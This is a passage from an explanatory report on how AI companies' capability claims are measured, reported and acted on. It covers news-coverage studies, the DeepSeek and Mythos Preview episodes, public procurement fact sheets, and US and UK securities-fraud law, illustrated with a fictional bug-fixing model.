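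Coders could rank AI claims much like claims about wine. For the fictional model Larch 2, the claim that it "fixed 328 of 400 bug reports from public projects" is weaker than "fixes 82% of software bugs", which is weaker than the headline claim that AI can now do a programmer's repairs. Finding a baseline is difficult because many launches have no peer-reviewed paper. Coders would have to fall back on the system card or the table of scores, which the company also writes. If the company exaggerated both there and in the launch post, the post would look accurate. An outside test, such as Epoch AI's test of o3, is a better baseline where one exists.

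AI companies also profit directly when people believe their claims. Yavchitz and colleagues found no sign that commercial funding mattered, since spin appeared in 45% of press releases about commercially funded trials and 49% of the others. This is weak evidence that profit doesn't matter, because the study covered only 70 releases and funding a trial is different from advertising one's own product. Universities with nothing to sell exaggerated in about a third of their releases, so exaggeration doesn't require a profit motive, but how much a profit motive adds is unknown.

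The finding about coverage doesn't apply equally to all AI companies. About half of the health releases got no coverage, so in principle exaggeration could have made the difference. A leading AI company can count on coverage of a major new model whatever the launch post says, so it risks even less coverage by being careful. But its customers and investors also read the launch post, and an exaggeration that doesn't increase coverage may still win a contract. A small start-up is in a position closer to a university's, because it has to compete for the attention of reporters who have never heard of it.

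Some claims reach the public without going through a press release or a reporter. OpenAI's withdrawn claim about the Erdős problems, for example, grew from one social media post to another. A study that compared only launch posts with newspaper articles would miss this unless it also coded executives' posts and interviews as a separate stage.

A published paper normally stays the same, but a launch post may change within days, as the one for GPT-6 Astra did, so coders would need dated copies. They would also need to judge separately whether each story matched the evidence available when it was published and whether it describes the product people can now use. A December 2024 story saying that o3 solved a quarter of FrontierMath might pass the first check and fail the second.

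Detecting understatement requires a bigger change to the method. Sumner's scale records exaggeration only when a release or story goes beyond the paper. If a system card reports a dangerous ability and the launch post leaves it out, coders would record no exaggeration. They would have to list the main risks in the system card first, then check which ones appear in the launch post and the news.

Goldacre's remedies would also need adapting. A company can name the people who checked an announcement and link each claim to its evidence, but there is no journal editor to publish a rival's correction. Names may matter more than they did in 2014, because a language model has no professional reputation to lose. A study reported in Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI now* estimated that AI had written nearly a quarter of American companies' press releases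 in 2024.

### What studies of AI news have measured

As of December 2026, no published study seems to follow individual claims from an AI company's evidence through its announcement and into the news. The growing research on AI news mostly measures tone, topics and sources.

Companies have a lot of influence over what gets reported about AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the institute's 2018 study of British media, in which nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

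The study closest to the press-release research is *Disappointment or hype?* by Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), who coded 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% focused mainly on benefits. The figure was 46% for articles that also quoted other people and 12% for articles that quoted nobody with a stake.

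The type of story may partly explain this pattern. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally quote the maker and describe what the product does well, while a reporter investigating a failure may get no comment. A positive article can also be accurate, and Vicsek and colleagues did not check the claims against evidence. The articles they studied also predate ChatGPT. Extravagant language was rare in these articles and usually confined to a sentence or two connected to someone from the industry. Articles more often said that AI had fallen short of its promises. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested parties gave more weight to drawbacks than benefits, because the journalists added their own criticism.

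Newer work also finds that journalists don't simply pass on hype. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The coverage was more critical than they had been led to expect, but it presented the spread of AI as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of large technology companies. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage emphasises caution more than innovation.

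Health coverage looks more positive. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21,773 items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news articles, research press releases and social media posts. The tone was generally positive and became more so. The risks mentioned were mostly wrong or poor information, and the items rarely explained that a language model generates its answers instead of looking them up. Zhou and colleagues compared whole channels and did not match individual releases with their papers and news stories, so their results can't show where a particular exaggeration began.

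That study suggests that labour is no longer much of an obstacle, since a language model did part of the work of cutting 62,783 items down to the relevant ones. The trainee-journalist experiment would take even less work to repeat. Researchers could write two versions of an AI announcement, one saying that a model "fixes 82% of software bugs" and the other that it "fixed 328 of 400 bug reports in our test", and give each to a different group of reporters. No AI company would need to cooperate, and the resulting stories would show whether the careful version interested reporters less and whether their headlines kept "in our test".

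## Judging what a claim did to public opinion and policy

To judge whether a company's claim changed public opinion or policy, one has to know what people believed before the claim, who heard it, and what else happened at about the same time. When worry about AI rises or a government restricts a model, people often attribute the change to an announcement that came shortly before, though the timing may be a coincidence.

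Suppose a company announces that its new model can do most of a programmer's work. Among people who heard the announcement, the share who worry about programmers' jobs rises from 40% to 48% over the next month. Among people who didn't hear it, the share rises from 40% to 45%. Something else, perhaps a round of layoffs, probably explains about 5 of the 8 points, which leaves 3 for the announcement. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the announcement. But people who hear about new models usually follow the news closely, so they may also have heard more about the layoffs. The 3 points could also be due to chance, since two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by 4 points when nobody has changed their mind.

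A claim may also result from the trend it is said to have caused. Some critics argue that talk of AI wiping out humanity has increased hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

With a government decision, it also helps to know what officials wanted before the claim and what reasons they gave afterwards. Those reasons aren't conclusive, because officials can cite a claim to support something they had already planned.

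### Experiments on what people believe

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who hears a claim. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, did this with product names. It surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about systems that steer and control speed but need the driver's constant attention. Each driver answered questions about two of five system names, picked at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The interviewers didn't say which carmaker used which name.

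According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of drivers asked about the name "Autopilot", which Tesla uses, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. At most 33% thought so for any other name. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

About 800 drivers considered each name, so a 15-point gap is far larger than chance would produce. The name may not explain the whole gap, though, because many drivers had probably already heard of Tesla's Autopilot. The survey also measured drivers' beliefs, not how they drove. IIHS describes fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car detected no hands on the wheel, but the crashes don't show whether the name had misled those drivers. Tesla's manual did call the steering function "hands-on", but far more people know a product's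 name than read its manual.

Explanations can correct some misunderstandings. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard, and half of them first got a short introduction to its symbols. Many who got the introduction could tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane, but they often couldn't say why.

The largest of these experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the UK. One group read five news-style headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits,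 and a control group read nothing.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than a catastrophe. The second experiment did suggest some distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people. The headlines may still distract people slightly, but the results are evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make people stop caring about present harms.

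Institutions may be easier to distract than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these experiments do not show whether such warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. For example, if a regulator assigns all ten of its staff to catastrophic risk, nobody is left to examine biased hiring software, however much the public cares about it. The participants also read headlines rather than companies' own statements, which people may trust less.

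Warnings about nearer harms may affect people more than warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public action. Several of them work for campaign and advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public, so an independent replication would be useful. If the conclusion is right, an executive's forecast of job losses may change opinion more than the same executive's warning about extinction.

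### What the 2026 surveys can show

Surveys in 2026 found that Americans were worried about AI and distrusted the people who run AI companies. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Survey | Answer | Earlier | Latest, 2026 |
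|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% in 2025 | 27% |
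| Quinnipiac University Poll | Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | | 74% |

The wording of a poll question greatly affects the results. The two questions about harm and good give 53% and 39%, probably in large part because Gallup offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of both, which 52% chose.

The timing of the changes doesn't link them to any particular company statement. Pew's largest rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. The figure then stayed about level until September. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, between the last two polls, with no visible effect on this answer. The announcement may have affected other beliefs, since the question was about people's daily lives, not hacking.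 Opposite changes in different groups can also offset each other in an average. Between 2025 and 2026, concern in Pew's surveys rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Quinnipiac also found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and noted that the poll followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents. We can't tell whether the warnings raised that figure without earlier answers to the same question. Political affiliation also seems to matter. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, although both groups could read the same company announcements.

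Low trust in AI executives doesn't show that people disbelieve their capability statements. Someone may accept every claim about what a model can do and still distrust the executives for building it. The Gallup question is even less relevant because it is about businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. Researchers would learn more by asking people whether they had heard a particular statement and what they think the model can do, then comparing their answers with test results.

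Politicians can respond to public worry without knowing what caused it. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if those standards slowed development.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

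In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company stated that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The number of hours DeepSeek reported is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million, using general formulas for the computing power that training needs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips for similar or worse performance, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes, while acknowledging that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. At the same $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. DeepSeek's run cost about an eleventh as much, which is impressive.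 But $5.6 million for one run isn't comparable to the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, research and staff.

Some news coverage made that comparison easier. Quartz reported that DeepSeek said the model had cost $5.6 million to train and develop, although the company's figure excluded much of the development cost.

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 16.86%, and the company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). DeepSeek's cost figure can't be the whole explanation, because it had been public for about a month. In that month, DeepSeek had released a newer model, R1, and its chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). *AI Stock Rout*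 (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) attributes the fall to DeepSeek's claim that R1 could do advanced tasks without the most advanced chips.

Other share prices help show what investors were thinking. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American companies whose business was most exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to the least exposed around the DeepSeek release, after allowing for general market movements. This fits a belief that AI would become cheaper, which is bad for a chip maker and good for companies that use AI. If investors had lost faith in AI itself, the most exposed companies should have done worse than the others. The finding doesn't separate the effect of the cost figure from that of the model being free to download.

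On the day of the crash, President Trump responded to DeepSeek's low cost in remarks that did not amount to a policy decision. He called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and said it would be good to get the same result without "spending billions and billions", according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

The lawmakers who wanted tighter export controls gave different reasons. On January 30, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the national security adviser to consider restricting another Nvidia chip, the H20. Their letter, included in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), discusses DeepSeek's chips and its users' data but not its costs. Moolenaar told Americans to be sceptical of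 DeepSeek's cost figure.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had already urged the government on January 2 to set strict limits in its new export rules (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Express Support and Call For Redlines*, 2025). Trump had ordered a review of export controls on January 20, a week before the crash. DeepSeek's success may have made the lawmakers' request more urgent, but it didn't create their position. Others took the same model as evidence that export controls didn't work.

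In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that DeepSeek passes American users' data to the party and slants information to match party propaganda (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, the lawmakers also said that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors (Claims Journal, 2025). That doesn't contradict DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3, because a company with 60,000 chips could train one model on the 2,048 that DeepSeek said it used.

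### Mythos Preview and the measures of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview a leap in hacking ability. The public evidence supports that claim for exploiting software flaws, but does not clearly support it for finding them. The model's 72% success rate against Firefox got far more attention than the limits of that test.

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI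 Model Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Anthropic's warning in April may not have led to the restrictions in June. The launch on June 9 is a more likely trigger for the withdrawal, since a model for general use poses a different risk from one that only selected partners have. Officials could also consult evidence from outside the company, such as the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, so it wasn't concerned only about Anthropic.

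The April claims may still have drawn officials' attention to the danger. Outsiders can't easily find out what the officials relied on. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration would not release information about an AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### An estimate that was too low

US export controls limited how powerful a chip American companies could sell to China, and Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within those limits. The government extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but DeepSeek still had enough of the chips to train V3. In their January 2025 letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi blamed delayed updates to the controls. If they were right, officials had underestimated how much Chinese engineers could do with a chip that met the original limits.

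This is an imperfect example. Nvidia sold the chip openly, so no company obviously understated anything. Officials may have accepted the risk knowingly to protect American sales, and the two lawmakers were judging with hindsight. The controls also seem to have hampered DeepSeek. Its chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

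Officials can also underestimate a model after its maker has published the evidence. Meyer (2025) wrote that DeepSeek appeared to have caught the Trump administration by surprise, days after Trump announced a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Yet DeepSeek had described V3's training and cost a month earlier. More disclosure would have helped only if someone in government had read and understood it.

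Officials seldom publish their reasons for not acting, so it would be hard to document a case in which they did nothing because a company had understated a danger.

### When a government is the customer

Local governments often have to choose AI products based mainly on what vendors tell them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created the AI FactSheet to help. This form contains 23 open questions for vendors on topics such as the product's purpose, training data and test results. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

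Many vendors explained clearly what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a way to measure performance but gave no number. The reported results were hard to interpret. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another said its product reduced report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, so an agency could not repeat a test or compare products fairly.

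Agencies wanted evidence to help them choose, while many vendors treated the form as an advertisement, partly because the coalition puts completed forms in a searchable public register. Publication also discouraged vendors from giving detail, since competitors could read the answers. Many vendors had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data that model was trained on. The coalition mainly checked that the forms were complete, not that the answers were accurate, and many agencies lacked the expertise to check the answers themselves.

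In Grossman's theory, a buyer treats a missing result as a bad one. Drawing that inference is harder when more than half of the forms have no results and the buyer doesn't know what a good answer would look like.

The forms worked better as a way to start a conversation. When one vendor wrote that a "mandatory human review process" dealt with bias, for example, an agency could ask who did the reviewing and how. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend adding pilot projects and independent audits, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. They didn't test whether the vendors' claims were true or track what the agencies bought, so their study shows that the forms gave buyers little basis for a decision but doesn't show whether the buyers chose badly.

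### Acting on a claim that may be wrong

Officials often have to decide before anyone can verify a claim. Suppose a company warns of something that would cause 200 units of damage, and a precaution costing 10 units would prevent it. The precaution is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 5% chance (10/200) of being true. An official can therefore reasonably act on a warning that is probably exaggerated.

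Suppose the true chance is 20%, but a reassuring company report leads the official to believe it is 2%. The official saves 10 by skipping the precaution and leaves the public with an expected loss of 40, a net cost of 30. If the true chance is 2% and an alarming report makes it look like 20%, the official spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 4, a net cost of 6. Understatement does more harm here because the precaution is cheap. If the precaution cost 150, the official would act only when the chance seemed higher than 75%. If a report then made a 20% chance look like 80%, the official would spend 150 to avoid an expected loss of 40, a net cost of 110. A report that made it look like 2% would change nothing, because the official would not act at 20% either.

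Premature rules do less damage if a government can reverse them quickly. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, so the harm was limited even if the danger was exaggerated. Laws and data centres are much harder to undo than a temporary restriction like this one.

Nobody has good estimates of the harm done by real statements. The Autopilot survey found misplaced trust but can't show how many crashes resulted, and the purchasing study doesn't show how much money agencies wasted. There is even less evidence on delayed protection. Overstatement is easier to notice than understatement, so counts of known cases will tend to make overstatement look like the larger problem, whether or not it is.

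## Deciding whether a claim defrauded investors

American investors who lose money because of a false capability statement usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. The rule forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers launch posts, interviews and social media posts as well as official filings, as long as investors could be expected to rely on them. To win, investors have to prove that the statement was false and important, that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about it, that the investors relied on it, and that it caused their loss.

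Suppose the maker of Larch 2, the fictional bug-fixing model, is listed on an American stock exchange. In March its chief executive tells investors, "Larch 2 fixes 82% of the bugs our customers send us, with no human help." The company's records show that the model fixes 51% on its own and that contractors fix most of the rest by hand. In September a newspaper reveals this, and the share price falls from $50 to $38 in a day.

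### The false statement

A court compares a statement with the facts on the day the company made it, so the March claim is false even if engineers raised the true rate to 82% by September.

The case would be harder if the chief executive had accurately said that Larch 2 "fixed 82% of the bugs in our test". Investors could still call this a half-truth, because it suggests that customers get similar results and the company knows they don't. Opinions get more protection, but in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would expect. For example, "We believe Larch 2 handles most bugs unaided" implies that someone checked the records.

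At the start of a case, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires investors to quote each statement they are challenging and explain why it was false. They normally can't demand the company's internal documents until a judge has ruled that their complaint is good enough. Most rulings on AI claims so far come from this early stage. A judge who lets a case continue has found that the investors' allegations would amount to fraud if proven.

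Many complaints fail at this stage. Shareholders of GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, alleged that it had exaggerated what its AI features could do and how much customers wanted them. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in August 2025 but allowed them to amend it. Disappointing sales of an AI feature don't by themselves show that the company misdescribed it.

### Materiality and puffery

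A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The gap between 82% and 51% is probably material if Larch 2 brings in most of the company's revenue, but it may not be if Larch 2 is a small experiment at a company that mainly sells printers.

The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose an unpublished test suggests a 2% chance that Larch 2 will damage customers' systems and cost the company half its value. The expected loss is 1% of the company's value. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss would be 10%, and the company would have much more trouble arguing that investors wouldn't care. Courts weigh both factors, though they don't calculate an expected loss this way.

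A worrying result can be material even when it isn't statistically significant. The Supreme Court decided this in *Matrixx* (2011), after the maker of a cold remedy had received a few reports that users lost their sense of smell. So an AI company that has seen a model do something dangerous three times can't argue from the small sample alone that the behavior didn't matter to investors.

Courts treat vague praise, or puffery, as immaterial because no reasonable investor would rely on it. The case against Upstart, a lending company that uses an AI model to assess borrowers, is a clear example. Shareholders sued after its share price collapsed in 2022. In September 2023 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that calling the model "fairly magical" was puffery, but allowed claims over measurable comparisons between the model and traditional credit scores to proceed. Unlike "fairly magical", such comparisons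 can be tested, since anyone with the loan records can check whether a model approves more borrowers at the same default rate.

By this standard, "Larch 2 is a game changer" is puffery and "Larch 2 fixes 82% of the bugs our customers send us" is a statement of fact. "Larch 2 is the best bug fixer on the market" is probably puffery too, though posting it above a table of test scores would be riskier. Precise claims are more useful to readers than vague ones, but under this doctrine they also give investors more to sue over.

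### Scienter

Scienter, the state of mind required for fraud, is often the hardest element to plead. A careless mistake is not enough. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires plaintiffs to allege facts that create a "strong inference" that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly. In *Tellabs* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

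Suppose the investors in the Larch 2 case know only that the figure was wrong and that the chief executive wanted the share price to rise. A judge would probably dismiss the suit, because nearly every chief executive wants that, and it is at least as likely that someone made an error in a spreadsheet as that the chief executive committed fraud. The innocent explanation becomes hard to believe if a former employee says that the chief executive received a weekly report with the 51% figure on its first page and approved the contractors' invoices.

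The engineers may have known the true figure when the chief executive didn't. This probably happens often, because claims pass from researchers to communications staff to executives. Courts disagree about when a company can be guilty of fraud if the person who spoke was honest. Many look for at least one senior person who knew the truth and had some part in the statement. A chief executive who never asked where the number came from may have been reckless, particularly if someone had raised doubts about it.

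Dated internal test results matter so much in these cases, and investors' lawyers look for former employees, because both can help show what the company knew when it made the claim. A company can badly mislead investors without committing fraud if it was so disorganised that nobody there realised the claim was false, and if nobody ignored a warning.

### Reliance

Few shareholders listen to a company's calls with investors, and thousands of them could not practically prove that they had heard a particular sentence. *Basic v. Levinson* allows a court to presume that anyone who bought a widely traded share at the market price relied indirectly on the company's public statements, because that price normally reflects public information. Without this presumption, investors would find it very hard to sue as a group.

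The company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement had no effect on the price. The statement could have had an effect even if the price didn't jump in March. If investors already believed that Larch 2 fixed about 82% of bugs, the false statement may have kept the price from falling.

Very general statements are also weaker grounds for a fraud claim. Investors sued Goldman Sachs over statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first". The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges should consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price, and an appeals court later ended the class action because the statements were so much vaguer than the news that lowered the shares. An AI company that says "safety is at the heart of what we do" before a specific safety failure could also argue that its statement was too generic to have affected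 the price.

### The loss

The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals* (2005) that investors must connect a falsehood to a later fall in the share's value, which typically happens when the truth comes out. Paying too much for a share isn't yet a loss, because the buyer may resell it at the same inflated price.

The Larch 2 shares fell by $12. If $3 of this reflects a bad day for all software companies and $1 reflects a weak sales forecast the company issued that morning, the remaining $8 is due to the revelation. Someone who bought in April and still held the shares when the newspaper story appeared can claim up to $8 per share. Someone who bought in April and sold in August, before the story, lost nothing to the fraud. Someone who bought in January, before the false statement, can't sue over it, because the rule protects buyers and sellers, not people who merely held their shares.

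The 1995 law also limits damages if the price rebounds. If the shares average $43 over the 90 days after the revelation, an investor who paid $50 can recover at most $7 per share.

A large fall in share price doesn't show that anyone lied. A shareholder who wanted to sue Nvidia over its record one-day loss in market value during the DeepSeek sell-off would still have had to identify a false statement by Nvidia.

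### Forecasts and the safe harbor

The 1995 law has a safe harbor that can protect companies that already file regular reports with the SEC from liability for their forecasts. A forecast is protected if the company labels it as a forecast and includes meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It is also protected if investors can't prove the speaker actually knew it was false. Proving recklessness, which is enough for a statement of present fact, is not enough for a forecast.

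Suppose the chief executive adds, "By next summer Larch 2 will fix 95% of our customers' bugs." If the company warns that progress depends on a new training method that has failed in two of three trials, the safe harbor probably applies. A warning that "technology is unpredictable" may be too general to qualify. Several appeals courts have read the law to protect a forecast with good warnings even if the speaker didn't believe the forecast.

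The safe harbor doesn't protect a claim about the present, even when the same sentence includes a forecast. In "Larch 2 already works without human help, and will soon do so for every customer," a court can separate the claim about how the model works now from the forecast about every customer.

Warnings can also be misleading. Facebook told investors that misuse of users' data *could* harm its business when, according to shareholders, the company knew that Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. A federal appeals court let their claim go ahead in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. If contractors are already fixing half the bugs, the maker of Larch 2 shouldn't warn that the product "may sometimes need human assistance".

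### Silence and understatement

In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission by not mentioning it, and tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert. If the maker of Larch 2 says nothing about human help, investors need some other rule that required disclosure. If it describes the bug fixing as automatic, it must also disclose the contractors.

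Silence is riskier for a company that is trading in its own shares, because it then has a duty either to disclose what it knows or not to trade. An AI company that buys shares back from its employees while hiding a breakthrough may therefore be defrauding them.

A company can defraud investors by understating good news, because they may sell their shares for too little. In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur found an enormous deposit of copper and zinc in Ontario. As rumours spread the next April, it issued a press release calling them exaggerated, then announced the discovery four days later. People who had sold their shares between the two announcements sued and won. *Basic v. Levinson* was also brought by shareholders who had sold, in their case after the company denied that it was discussing a merger. A listed AI company that plays down a powerful unreleased model could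 face the same kind of claim if its share price jumps when the truth emerges.

These suits are uncommon, partly because good news leaves most shareholders richer. When the hidden fact is a danger, its effect on the share price is harder to predict. Suppose the makers of Larch 2 conceal that it can break into a company's network. If an attack on a customer reveals this, the shares may fall. If a research paper reveals it, investors may conclude that the model is more powerful than they thought, and the shares may rise. The public was misled about the same danger in both cases, but shareholders have suffered a loss they can sue over only in the first.

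Hospitals or government agencies that were unprepared for an attack can't sue under Rule 10b-5 unless they bought or sold the AI company's shares, so the number of securities suits is a poor measure of how often companies understate danger.

### How many suits, and how they end

Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions with Stanford Law School, counted 7 AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. These are a small share of the 200 or more securities class actions that investors file in a typical year. The count includes complaints about weak demand or spending as well as complaints about false claims of what a model can do.

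Courts have decided too few AI cases to calculate a useful success rate. Judges dismiss roughly half of all securities class actions, most of the others settle, and very few reach trial. A settlement doesn't establish whether the statement was false, since a company may pay to avoid the expense of continuing. A new suit, such as the securities suit Microsoft has faced since August 2026, establishes even less, because cases that recent usually consist only of allegations.

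The SEC has an easier task than private investors because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. Some of the laws it enforces require only negligence. In March 2024 it announced its first settlements over AI washing, with two investment advisers:

- Delphia told clients that it used their spending and social media data in a machine-learning system to pick investments. The SEC found that it had no such system, and that it kept making the claim even after admitting this to SEC examiners. It paid $225,000.
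- Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found that it couldn't support these claims, and it paid $175,000.

Neither firm admitted or denied the findings, and the penalties were small. The claims were about whether the technology existed or did what the firm described, which is far easier to establish than whether a real model is as reliable as its maker says.

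The SEC's January 2025 order against Presto Automation is closer to the Larch 2 example. Presto, a listed company, sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders, but it imposed no fine.

The best-known criminal case also centres on hidden human labour. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million from investors by telling them that the app used AI to complete purchases without human help. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand. If a jury accepted these allegations, scienter would be much easier to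 prove than in most AI cases, because a founder who hires people to enter orders by hand would know that the app wasn't completing them on its own.

### Companies that aren't listed

Nate was a private company, but Rule 10b-5 and the criminal fraud laws apply to private shares too. Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos was also private, was found guilty in 2022 of defrauding investors with false claims about what its machines could do.

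Investors in private companies have to prove directly that they relied on a false statement, because there is no public market price that would have reflected it. This is often easy for a venture capital fund that received a slide deck and asked questions about it, but much harder for an employee who accepted shares as pay after reading the company's blog. Private companies don't get the safe harbor for forecasts, although judges have long been reluctant to find fraud in a forecast that came with specific warnings.

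A private AI company's statements can affect the share prices of listed companies that supply it or invest in it, but those companies' shareholders may be unable to sue it. In *Menora Mivtachim v. Frutarom* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York ruled that people who had bought shares in one company couldn't sue another company for false statements about itself, even though the first was acquiring the second. By that reasoning, someone who bought shares in a chip maker because of a private AI laboratory's exaggerated claim couldn't sue the laboratory over it.

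Some disputes belong in state courts, such as Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many cases about directors' duties and the sale of whole companies. Someone who bought a company for an AI system that didn't work may sue there for fraud or breach of contract. A customer misled by the same claim has different remedies under consumer law.

### How UK law differs

In the UK, section 90A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets investors in a listed company sue over false information in its official announcements and reports. A senior manager must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about it, so carelessness isn't enough, as in the US. An omission counts only if a manager knew that it was dishonest concealment. The law covers information that the company releases through recognised channels, which usually excludes a remark in a podcast.

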